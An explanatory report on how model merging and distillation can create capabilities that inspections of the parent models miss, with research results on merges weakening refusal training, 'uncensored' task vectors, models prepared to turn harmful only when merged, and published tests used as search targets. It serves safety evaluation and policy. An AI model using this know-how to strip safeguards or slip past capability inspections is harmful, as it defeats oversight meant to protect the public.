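The search is slower than its amount of computation suggests, because generating text one token at a time leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. Mencattini and colleagues tested eight merged models on 1,000 problems each in 12 hours, using an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. At that rate, 1,000 models would take 62 days. Data-centre hardware is much faster. In *SLIM*, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) spent 3.9 to 5.2 hours of H100 time on 36 merges of slightly larger models, each evaluated on five different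 tests. At that rate, 1,000 merges would take one H100 about five or six days.

The layer search ran for 100 rounds of 128 candidates. It used more computing than the search over weights, about three times as much if each candidate answered one batch of 200 problems.

### Whether the capability was new

WizardMath scored 83.2% on GSM8K in English and 18.4% on the 250 Japanese test problems, which are translated from the same set. Its mathematics was fine, but it often misread the Japanese or wrote its reasoning in English, which counted as a wrong answer even when the number was right. An inspector who tested WizardMath in English would have found more mathematical ability than the merged model showed in Japanese.

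Two other results show that the test also understated what the parents could do in Japanese. With worked examples in the prompt, the best parent scored 38.8 and the merge 50.0, so the gap shrank from 22 points to 11. Light fine-tuning raised WizardMath's score from 18.4 to 43.2, about three quarters of the way to the merge's 52.0. An inspector who tried different prompts and a little fine-tuning, as some proposals for testing open-weight models would require, would have anticipated most of this capability.

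Akiba and colleagues make the stronger claim that the merged model has an emergent capability, because it solved some problems that none of its parents solved. But they scored the parents under the Japanese-only rule. If WizardMath can solve a problem in English and Shisa Gamma can read it in Japanese but not solve it, both fail the test, and a merged model could pass just by combining those two skills. To show that the merge did more than this, they would need to count the problems it solved that WizardMath also failed in English.

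Sakana AI's team gives one example of a question that no parent model could answer and that translation would not have fixed. It asks for the sum of the dates of two Setsubun festivals, which fall on the day before the first day of spring. The merged model answered correctly. WizardMath got it wrong even in English because it treated Setsubun as the first day of spring. Shisa Gamma correctly placed Setsubun earlier, but it got one of the two dates wrong and failed to add them. The merged model still joined a fact from one parent with arithmetic from another, but this is the kind of joining that matters most for restricted skills. However, this is a single example, and the team picked it.

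In another of their examples, however, the merged model failed. Asked for the inner volume of three boxes with thick walls, WizardMath gave the right answer in English and a wrong one in Japanese. The merged model also got it wrong, so some of the mathematical ability was lost in the merge.

The merge's improvement in general Japanese was apparently a partial recovery of abilities that fine-tuning had damaged or hidden in Shisa Gamma, one of its parents. The merge scored 77.7 on a Japanese quiz, while no parent scored above 69.0, even though the search had not optimized for quizzes. However, the Japanese model that Shisa Gamma's makers had fine-tuned to create it scored 89.5 on the same quiz. On a reading test, that earlier model scored 90.6, Shisa Gamma 73.9 and the merge 89.5.

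The same team's vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, more clearly combines the abilities of two models. The team merged Shisa Gamma, which cannot process images, with the language part of LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, an English model that can. On 50 questions about Japanese scenes, LLaVA scored 41.1 and the merged model 51.2 on a measure of how closely the wording matches a reference answer. Shown the carp-shaped streamers that Japanese families fly in spring, LLaVA made up a name for them, while the merged model named them correctly. The merged model also called a green traffic light "blue", as Japanese speakers do. Answers in other languages again scored zero, so the score gap overstates the gain, but the examples show the merged model using knowledge from a text-only model to interpret pictures.

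### A search needs a test it can score

The program selects merges only by their score, so anyone using it to target a skill needs a test of that skill that a computer can mark thousands of times. School mathematics is ideal for this, and so is much of hacking, where an exploit either works or doesn't. Much of the skill behind a biological weapon lies in laboratory work, where one trial can take weeks. A searcher would have to use written questions instead, and a merge that does well on those may be of little use in the laboratory. Evolutionary merging is therefore probably a more practical route to restricted skills in computing than in biology.

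The search can use a small test, though. Mencattini and colleagues repeated the Japanese mathematics search with random samples of the problems. They first ran each parent on the full set, then used item response theory, a statistical method from school examinations, to estimate how a merged model would do on the problems it had not attempted. With 100 problems and 175 trials, the search took 21 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the resulting model scored 42%, against 49% for Sakana AI's model under the same conditions. With 20 problems, the score was 34%. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes their free software library for the method. Two widely used open-source packages, mergekit and Optuna Hub, also include evolutionary merging.

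Almost anyone who understands a skill could put together a few dozen marked questions on it. Inspectors could even supply them by accident, because someone could use a published test for a dangerous capability as the target of a search.

A merged model can also pick up skills that its score doesn't measure. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) merged four image generators at Sakana AI and scored the candidates only on Japanese captions. The resulting model still handled English captions, and its pictures for the two languages matched each other more closely than those of any parent. Even the person who made a merged model may therefore not know everything it can do.

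### Later searches

The Japanese mathematics model leaves it unclear how well merging combines two skills when there is no language barrier. Abrantes and colleagues tested this by merging an earlier version of WizardMath with AgentEvol, an agent that carries out tasks on websites. Both models are based on Llama 2 7B. Their algorithm, M2N2, keeps a pool of models and repeatedly merges two of them. It picks partners that succeed where the other fails, and it searches for the point in the weights where the mixing ratio should change.

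| Model | School mathematics | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| WizardMath 7B v1.0 | 74.2 | 0.0 |
| AgentEvol 7B | 6.3 | 88.9 |
| Merge by M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 |
| Merge by CMA-ES, one setting per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 |

M2N2's merged model kept nearly all of the shopping skill and a little over half of the mathematics. Merging did combine two skills that neither parent had together, but the loss in mathematics would matter a great deal if the task needed expert-level ability. Each method had 1,000 evaluations and ran for about a day on four H100s. In 2025, Abrantes and colleagues knew of no standard way to measure whether two models are compatible before merging them.

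Evidence that merged models can outperform the models they were made from has grown since 2024, mostly on small models. In *EvoGM*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) made ten specialists from Qwen2.5-1.5B, each trained on a different kind of instruction data, and searched for merges that did well on eight tests outside that training. Their program learns from past merges how to improve weak ones, and uses the best merges from each round to create the next. It had 200 labelled examples per test. The merge beat the best specialist on six of the eight tests, scoring 43.4% against 32.5% on GSM8K and 53.7% against 37.6% on problems about networks of connected points.

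These margins are too large to be due to chance, since each final test had up to 1,000 questions. But a plain average of the specialists scored 39.7% on GSM8K, two thirds of the way from the best specialist's score to the searched merge's. The base model scored 15.5%, and fine-tuning on other material more than doubled that, which suggests that the base had more mathematical ability than the test prompts drew out. On the network problems, plain averaging scored 19.7%, so the search mattered a lot there and the result is harder to dismiss.

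Mencattini and colleagues report a similar result across languages. They merged Italian, English, German and Dutch models, and the merged model beat each specialist on school science questions in its own language, by 19 points in Dutch and 4 in English. The large Dutch gain resembles Sakana AI's, because the English model could already answer 75% of the questions in English, while the Dutch model could answer only 50% in Dutch. The English gain is better evidence that a merged model can surpass its parents, but it is small. In a separate mathematics experiment, they merged an Italian model with itself to check whether the search was merely fitting the model to the format of the questions. Its score fell, so the gains from merging it with a mathematics model did depend on the second parent.

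*Black-box Model Merging for Language-Model-as-a-Service with Massive Model Repositories* (2025) describes a search over more than 100 adapters that a company hosts for its customers. None of the adapters was made for the target task, and the person running the search cannot see their parameters. The merge scored over ten points higher than the best competing method and also beat the best single adapter. When the same method had to combine several specialists into one model that could do all of their tasks, it scored 38.0, while the separate specialists averaged 56.1. Merging for one skill is much easier because the search can discard whatever interferes with that skill, instead of having to keep everything. Hosting also matters for enforcement, because if companies offered such a service, people could merge models whose weights they had never held, although the company could at least see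 them doing it.

The number of trials needed to find a good merge has also fallen. Jeong and colleagues test each parent model alone and every pair merged in equal shares, which for eight parents means 8 + 28 = 36 models. They then fit a quadratic formula to the scores and use it to choose the proportions for the final merge. In three of four comparisons, that merge was about as good as or better than one found by an evolutionary search with 150 to 200 trials.

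A formula that predicts the performance of merged models from a few measurements might help inspectors, but it was less dependable for single skills than for average scores. It ranked 150 unseen mixtures of all eight parents almost correctly by their average score over five skills, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 for the two base models. On mathematics, with parents made from Google's Gemma 2 9B, the correlation was −0.24, so an inspector using the formula would have been slightly more likely to rank weaker models above stronger ones than the reverse.

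## Merging models that each passed a safety test

The searches that produced the Japanese mathematics model and its successors scored candidates only on skill, so they don't show how merging affects safety training. A model can pass a safety test because it has dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it, or because it lacks that knowledge. Developers add refusal late, by fine-tuning, and merging can weaken it like any other fine-tuned trait. Knowledge comes mostly from pre-training, or from the further training that makes a specialist model. Merging can therefore weaken a model's refusals without adding knowledge, or add knowledge while the model continues to refuse.

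Nearly all the research is about refusal, which is easier to measure than dangerous knowledge. For open-weight models, refusal matters less to an inspector, because anyone with the weights can train it away. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few malicious training examples can be enough, and that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal by accident. A merge that stops refusing is mostly a problem for people who built it in good faith and for their users, but one that knows more than its parents about something dangerous would undermine the inspections.

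### Whether the merged model still refuses

Hammoud and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, showing that the usual merging methods, applied without regard to safety, could carry a badly aligned parent's behaviour into the merged model. They gave each model a fixed list of harmful prompts and used Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, to judge the answers. But the badly aligned parent would have failed inspection on its own, so the paper does not show that merging two models that each pass can produce one that fails.

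In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied the more ordinary case of a builder adding a skill to a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. They started from chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. To each they added either a harmless mathematics skill or the task vector of an "uncensored" version, whose refusals had been removed. They used four merging methods, each at five strengths, which produced 120 merged models. They tested each one on 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed that it was.

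Before merging, Qwen gave harmful answers to 20% of the requests, Llama to 17% and Mistral to 48%. Adding the mathematics skill never raised the rate for Qwen or Llama, and at some strengths the rate fell to 9% and 7%. Most of that improvement came from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text, so refusal probably did not change. Adding the uncensored task vector raised the rate to as much as 61% on Qwen and 54% on Llama. On Mistral, both additions raised the rate, to between 51% and 65%. The choice of merging method changed the rate by at most 3.5 points.

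Harmless additions can make even a well-aligned model less safe. An adapter trained on general instructions raised Qwen's rate of harmful responses from 20% to 28%. Ma, Shi and colleagues also found that a low rate on a fixed list of requests did not predict how well a model would resist determined attempts to get around its refusals.

In July 2026, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues published *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, an experiment in merging two models with different kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google chat model, to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, and another to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They then merged the two in equal shares using four methods: plain averaging, SLERP (which averages along an arc between the two sets of weights), TIES, and DARE combined with TIES.

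| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harm graded correctly (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B before fine-tuning | 28.7 | 0.3 | 92.9 |
| Harm classifier | 0.8 | 77.0 | 100.0 |
| Refusal-trained model | 88.0 | 0.8 | 73.8 |
| Merged by averaging | 81.1 | 12.7 | 81.0 |
| Merged by SLERP | 81.2 | 12.9 | 80.5 |
| Merged by TIES | 82.2 | 0.6 | 74.3 |
| Merged by DARE and TIES | 85.3 | 0.8 | 72.9 |

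Merging left refusal almost intact, although one parent hardly ever refused. Accuracy at grading harm fell below the 25% expected from guessing. The two task vectors were almost exactly orthogonal, so they didn't oppose each other. But the refusal vector was four to five times as large as the classifier's in every layer. The refusal model had been trained on 262,000 examples and the classifier on 9,000. Even halved, the refusal vector was at least twice the size of the classifier's full vector. TIES also favours large changes, and it kept the refusal-trained model's sign in 73.5% of sign conflicts.

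Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. Grading should have recovered if the size of the task vector were the only problem. It stayed at 10.5% with averaging and SLERP and at 0.4% with TIES. Only the combined DARE and TIES merge improved, to 20.0%, and its refusal rate dropped to 29.2%. Size clearly matters, but something else is also destroying the classifier's skill. Merging the two original vectors after scaling them to equal size would help to isolate the effect of size, but they leave that to future work. The experiment covers one very small model, one pair of skills and one mixing share.

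Merged models refused harmful requests much less often when the safety model was combined with more specialists. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, merged five specialists made from small Qwen 3.5 models, for mathematics, coding, languages, following instructions and safety. They varied how long the specialists trained and tested the merges on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. At 4 billion parameters, the highest refusal rate was 25.5% with plain averaging, 50% with task arithmetic and 68.5% with TIES. At 0.8 billion parameters, no method got above 24%.

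One method from Kozodoi and colleagues adds specialists one at a time and keeps each only if the merged model's accuracy improves. The resulting models refused at most 23% of requests, and the researchers suspect that the method sometimes dropped the safety specialist because it hurt accuracy. An evolutionary search like Sakana AI's has the same weakness, since a search that scores models only on mathematics does not select for refusals.

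These results conflict less than they seem to, because the refusals came from different places. In the merges by Ma, Shi and colleagues, the shared starting model already refused, and merging added a change to that model. In the five-way merges, the safety training was in one of five task vectors, and averaging cut it to a fifth of its strength. Choudhary and colleagues only halved their safety vector, which was very large. So if two specialists descend from the same well-aligned chat model and both still refuse, their merge will probably pass the same refusal test. Zhou and Rodolà found a similar pattern for bad habits, which survived an equal mix almost completely when both parents had them. This prediction about refusals assumes that nobody has tampered with the parents. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that people can deliberately prepare models that pass alone but turn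 harmful when merged.

### Repairs and their cost in skill

Several groups have tried to protect refusals by treating the safety-relevant parts of a model separately. SafeMERGE, the method of Djuhera and colleagues, repairs a chat model that has become less safe through fine-tuning:

1. Train a separate safety adapter on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Between 100 and 2,500 examples are enough.
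2. For each layer, subtract the weights of the original base model from those of the chat model. The difference shows roughly which way safety training moved that layer.
3. Measure how closely the later fine-tuning of the layer lines up with that direction.
4. Where the match falls below a threshold, mix in the same layer of the safety adapter. Leave the other layers alone.

The method was tested on four Llama and Qwen models, each fine-tuned once on school mathematics and once on medical questions. The share of harmful answers on one test was 12.5% to 28.3% before the method was applied and 7.5% to 11.1% afterwards. Accuracy rose in six of the eight cases, and the largest drop was 0.4 points.

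Cruder repairs lose much more accuracy. One method in the comparison subtracts an unsafe model's task vector from the whole fine-tuned model, the same negation that reduced GPT-2's toxicity. On Llama 2 with medical questions, it cut harmful answers from 12.5% to 5.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.6% to 57.1%, close to the 55.2% the model scored before any medical training. SafeMERGE is an easier case than most merges, because it combines one specialist with an adapter made for the purpose.

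Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, took on the harder problem of merging an assistant that refuses with specialists that often don't. Their method uses sample questions to estimate how much each weight matters for safety, mathematics or coding. It selects the weights that matter both in the base model and in the fine-tuned one. If two or more task vectors claim the same weight, it drops that weight's change from all of them, so safety and skill end up altering different parts of the model. For Llama 3 8B, merging an assistant, a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist gave these results:

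| Model | Harmful answers on HarmBench (%) | School mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 21.5 | 81.1 |
| Mathematics specialist | 42.0 | 79.0 |
| Coding specialist | 61.3 | not tested |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 32.0 | 13.1 |
| Merged by TIES | 41.3 | 53.0 |
| Merged by LED-Merging | 20.8 | 52.4 |

The merged model refuses about as well as the assistant, but it scores more than 26 points lower in mathematics than either parent tested. The paper's summary gives the retained skill as 95%, yet the merged model's score of 52.4 is only 66% of the specialist's 79.0. Most of this loss comes from merging rather than from the protection, since TIES lost almost as much and gave twice as many harmful answers. On Mistral 7B, the protection itself lowered the mathematics score. LED-Merging cut harmful answers to 16%, against 55.8% for task arithmetic, but scored 50.3% in mathematics,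 compared with 60.9% for task arithmetic and 75.4% for the specialist.

Ma, Shi and colleagues have a prototype that needs no harmful training data. It compares a task vector with the changes that removing refusals makes to the weights, and strips out the overlap before merging. For one uncensored version of Qwen, this cut the merged model's rate of harmful answers from 46% to 18% with no loss in mathematics. For a version uncensored by a different method, the rate fell only from 47% to 45%.

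An honest builder can use these methods to avoid accidentally making a model less safe, and a site that hosts models could encourage their use. But they don't stop someone who wants a merged model that won't refuse harmful requests.

### Whether the merged model knows more that is dangerous

The best published numbers on dangerous knowledge come from *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), a study of how to fix the overconfidence that models acquire when developers train them to follow instructions. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier mixed the instruction-tuned model's weights with those of its base model. Since this could also undo safety training, they tested the mixes on ToxiGen, which concerns hateful language, and on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Higher scores are safer on ToxiGen but mean more hazardous knowledge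 on WMDP.

| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 10% | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% (instruction-tuned model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

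Mixing even a little of the base model back in sharply lowered the safety score. At 10% base, Qwen lost more than 24 points on ToxiGen. Scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed, with all of Qwen's mixes between 60% and 63%. ToxiGen is an imperfect measure of refusal, though, because a model may handle hateful language badly and still refuse to help with a weapon.

Hu and colleagues argue that releasing a merge of a base model and its instruction-tuned version adds no risk. They call the base model the "Safety Floor" because it has had no safety training and is already public. They reason that the merged model must be at least as safe as the base model alone.

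Their own results don't quite support the second step. Every Gemma mix scored higher on WMDP than both of its parents, beating the better one by up to 2.4 points. Qwen's mixes scored up to 1.7 points above the base, and they were also slightly worse than the base on ToxiGen. A couple of points on a multiple-choice test would hardly change what anyone could do. But the study's main finding is that mixing can beat both parents on ordinary knowledge, and it would be odd if this didn't extend to hazardous subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a broad and difficult exam, the best Gemma-3-12B mix scored 44.3%, against 42.4% for the base and 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model.

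The base model is also a poor benchmark for usefulness. Gemma's base followed precise instructions 19% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77%. A mix with 10% of the base followed them 76% of the time, but its safety score was much lower than the instruction-tuned version's. The mix still adds little to what a determined person can already do, because fine-tuning can teach a public base model to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. Hu and colleagues are probably right about the size of the added risk for this kind of merge, though more because fine-tuning is cheap than because the base sets a limit.

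### Merging two specialists

The argument doesn't apply when both parents are specialists. A mix of a base model and its instruction-tuned version lies between two models that anyone can already download and test. A merge of two specialists adds both task vectors to the base, so it contains knowledge the base lacks, and the base's score is not an upper limit on the merge's. The more dangerous parent doesn't reliably set a limit either, because the merge can be more dangerous than both parents if a task needs one skill from each.

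A merged model can get right what both specialists get wrong, as one harmless example shows. In *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging* (2026), researchers used TIES to merge two specialists that judge whether two pieces of code do the same job. The merged model correctly classified 839 samples from one specialist's test set and 1,758 from the other's that both specialists got wrong. The researchers credit the combination of complementary task vectors. But the task is a yes-or-no judgement, so some of those samples may have been close calls that a small shift in the weights tipped the right way. This is weaker evidence than a merged model solving a multi-step problem that neither parent could solve.

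A dangerous merge would also have to keep enough of each parent's skill, and the evidence that merges do this is mixed. *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) compares merged models with their specialist parents across seven merging methods, three sets of models and five subjects, and finds large shortfalls that vary considerably by subject. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had much better results with a far bigger model. *Command A* (2025), its report on a model with 111 billion parameters, says that a simple weighted average of specialists lost only 1.8% of their performance on average. Coding suffered most, and very few of the merges Cohere tried failed badly at anything. Cohere trained the specialists itself, which probably helped, but the result suggests that skills are easier to combine in larger models.

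No published study appears to have merged two specialist models that were each acceptable on their own and then tested the result for a restricted capability. The sweep by Hu and colleagues comes closest, but neither parent model was a specialist, and the WMDP benchmark tests a model's knowledge rather than its ability to carry out an attack. A laboratory or government institute may have run such a test privately.

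A useful experiment would test both the parents and the merged model with refusals removed, since otherwise a model that had only stopped refusing could be mistaken for one that had gained a capability. It would also need a comparison model trained on both parents' specialist data, to show how much of the combined skill merging can achieve. For now, any estimate of the risk has to come from harmless skills such as mathematics and coding, where merging has preserved anywhere from almost all to almost none of the parents' skill.

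## DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled small models

Merging two specialist models often loses skill because their weights interfere with each other. Distillation avoids that problem because the student learns from the teacher's text, so their weights are never combined. The best-known demonstration came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems at length in writing before it answers. DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 samples, most of them written by an earlier version of R1. One of the six was built from Qwen2.5-32B, which solved about one in six problems on a hard American mathematics exam before distillation and nearly three in four afterward.

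### From output probabilities to written reasoning

Researchers first used distillation to compress models. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, trace it to a 2006 paper on model compression and to 2015 work by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. In the 2015 method, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible output. For a language model, that means minimising, at each position in a text,

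loss = −Σ_v p_T(v) · log p_S(v),

where *v* runs over all the tokens the models know, p_T is the teacher's probability for a token and p_S is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If the teacher gives "doctor" 60% and "physician" 30%, the student learns that both words fit, which a single written sentence would not show.

This method needs the teacher's full list of probabilities, and its simplest form also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. Outsiders rarely have that much access to a closed model, so they fine-tune the student on the teacher's written answers instead. The ordinary fine-tuning loss treats the token the teacher wrote as the only right one, so the student gets less information from each token.

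Reasoning traces make this kind of distillation more effective because the student trains on the working as well as the result. Boizard and colleagues measured the difference by having one teacher, Qwen3-235B, answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off, then training one set of students on each version. On open-ended mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 66.3 when trained with the traces and 45.0 without them. The traces were 5 to 20 times as long as the plain answers, so training on them took proportionally more compute.

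### How DeepSeek made the students

DeepSeek published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The steps that matter for the students are these:

1. Start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Fine-tune it on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, then apply reinforcement learning. In this kind of training the model writes 16 answers to each question, a program marks them, and an update to the weights makes the better answers more likely.
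2. Give the resulting model a large set of questions with known answers and have it write several solutions to each.
3. Keep only the correct solutions. Fixed rules can check a number or run a program against tests. For questions that rules can't mark, DeepSeek-V3 compares the solution with a reference answer.
4. Throw out traces that mix languages or contain long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 samples remain.
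5. Add about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, many of them reused from the data that DeepSeek had already used to fine-tune V3.
6. Fine-tune each of the six students on the whole set for two to three epochs, meaning two to three passes through the data.

The final set has 804,745 samples, of which 49% are mathematics, 26% code, 22% general tasks, and 3% science and logic. The samples average 5,355 tokens, and those in mathematics average 6,094.

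Four of the six students started from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the two smallest of which were already specialised in mathematics. The other two students started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. None of the six shares a base with R1, so nobody could have merged R1 into them by averaging weights.

DeepSeek did not train the students with reinforcement learning, although it expected that doing so would improve them substantially. R1 itself went through another round of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples, partly to make it more helpful and less harmful. Because the students did not go through that round, any caution they have comes from the fine-tuning data or from their own starting models.

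### What the students gained

DeepSeek compared its distilled models with other companies' models, not with the models they were trained from. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) have since tested one of those original models, Qwen2.5-32B, in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested another, the smallest Qwen model, on one of the same exams in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. Their settings differ slightly from DeepSeek's, but the gaps between the original and distilled models' scores are far too large for that to matter.

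The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single try. AIME 2024 is a 30-problem math contest for strong high-school students, and MATH-500 is a set of easier math problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
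| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before | – | 62.6 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before | 16.8 | 70.1 | 34.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
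| DeepSeek-R1 (related to the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

An inspector who tested Qwen2.5-32B in 2024 would have found it weak at contest mathematics. The gain in science is more surprising, because only about 10,000 of the training samples were science questions. Most of the 27-point rise on GPQA must therefore come from a general habit of working through problems, or from better use of knowledge the model already had. Someone could probably improve a model's answers in biology or chemistry by training it mostly on mathematics and code, and no filter for dangerous topics would catch that data.

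DeepSeek highlighted the smallest student, which beat GPT-4o at mathematics. It also had a higher rating on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, 954 against 759. But it scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o on the science questions and solved about half as many problems on LiveCodeBench.

Answering each problem many times narrows the gap between the students and R1. When each model answers every AIME problem 64 times and submits its most common answer, the 70B student scores 86.7%, the same as R1, and the 7B student scores 83.3%, one problem fewer out of 30. A user with a weak student and plenty of computing power can therefore get close to the stronger model, at least where answers are short enough to compare and count.

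### What the training cost

The paper's token counts allow an estimate of the computing. The set has 804,745 × 5,355 ≈ 4.31 × 10⁹ tokens. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, one epoch takes

- 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4.31 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the 32B student, and
- 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (4.31 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP for the 70B student.

Training for two to three epochs comes to 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the 32B student and 3.6–5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for the 70B student. The rule leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the square of a text's length. Including that part would add about a tenth at this average length, and somewhat more if a few traces are very long.

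An H100 running at 40% of its peak would need 1,150 to 1,700 hours to train the 32B student and 2,500 to 3,800 to train the 70B one. At $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumes for the similar H800, the 32B student would cost roughly $2,300 to $3,400 and the 70B one $5,000 to $7,500. DeepSeek also spent 5,000 H800 hours, or $10,000, creating the one set of samples used for all six students.

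Training the teacher took far more compute than fine-tuning the students. Reinforcement learning for R1 and its experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, took 142,000 H800 GPU hours. Training DeepSeek-V3-Base beforehand on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the 70B student used at most 0.16% of that, and fine-tuning the 32B student at most 0.08%. Runs this small fall well below the compute thresholds in most AI laws. The students also depend on the compute-intensive training of the Qwen and Llama models, but anyone can download those.

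### Distillation against reinforcement learning

A developer could also apply reinforcement learning directly to the small model, without a teacher. DeepSeek tried this on Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, using questions in mathematics, coding and science.

| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 | 58.45 |
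| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 71.55 |

Boizard and colleagues give these averages. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on small models takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. The claim about computing power is a little overstated. At 512 answers per step, the run produced about 5.1 million answers. If they were as long as the distillation samples, generating them and training on them would take around 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, three to four times as much as distilling the 32B student. The real difference in cost was probably larger, because chips are slow at generating text, but a small company could still afford the run.

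The French company Mistral wrote in *Magistral* (2025) that its findings with a 24-billion-parameter model contradict DeepSeek's. It trained one copy on traces from its larger model Magistral Medium and another by reinforcement learning alone. Without majority-vote scores, the distilled copy averaged 54.2 and the other 53.8, which is practically a tie. The distilled copy was better at programming, and the other was better at science questions and on MATH-500. Boizard and colleagues cite averages of 60.71 and 58.91 as support for distillation, but those count each year's AIME twice, once for single tries and once for a majority vote.

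The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Mistral started from a model already tuned to follow instructions, while DeepSeek started from a raw base model. Mistral also cut about 500,000 usable mathematics problems to 38,000 that were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Mistral's teacher model, which scored 73.6% on AIME 2024, was weaker than R1, so distillation had less capability to transfer.

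How distillation compares with reinforcement learning also depends on the difficulty of the test. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained from Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning averaged 93.6% on three easier mathematics tests, compared with 91.4% for DeepSeek's distilled model. Hu and colleagues ran the same reinforcement-learning model on AIME 2024, where it scored 50.6%, far below the distilled model's 72.6%. Distillation from a strong teacher seems to help most on problems that the student could hardly solve before.

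Mistral got its best results by combining distillation with reinforcement learning. Applying reinforcement learning to the distilled model raised its average single-try score from 54.2 to 58.2 and its AIME 2024 score from 65.4% to 70.7%. Someone who wants a capable small model can therefore use both methods, getting most of the capability from distillation at low cost.

### Whether the student can solve new problems

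A higher score can mean that a model solves problems it never solved before, or that it now solves reliably what it used to solve occasionally. The measure for telling these apart is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* tries is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time looks hopeless in a single try, but pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%. In practice *p* is unknown, so researchers draw *n* answers, count the number *c* that are correct, and calculate

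pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 5 correct answers out of 40, for example, pass@8 is about 69%.

Average accuracy and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the model now never solves the second problem.

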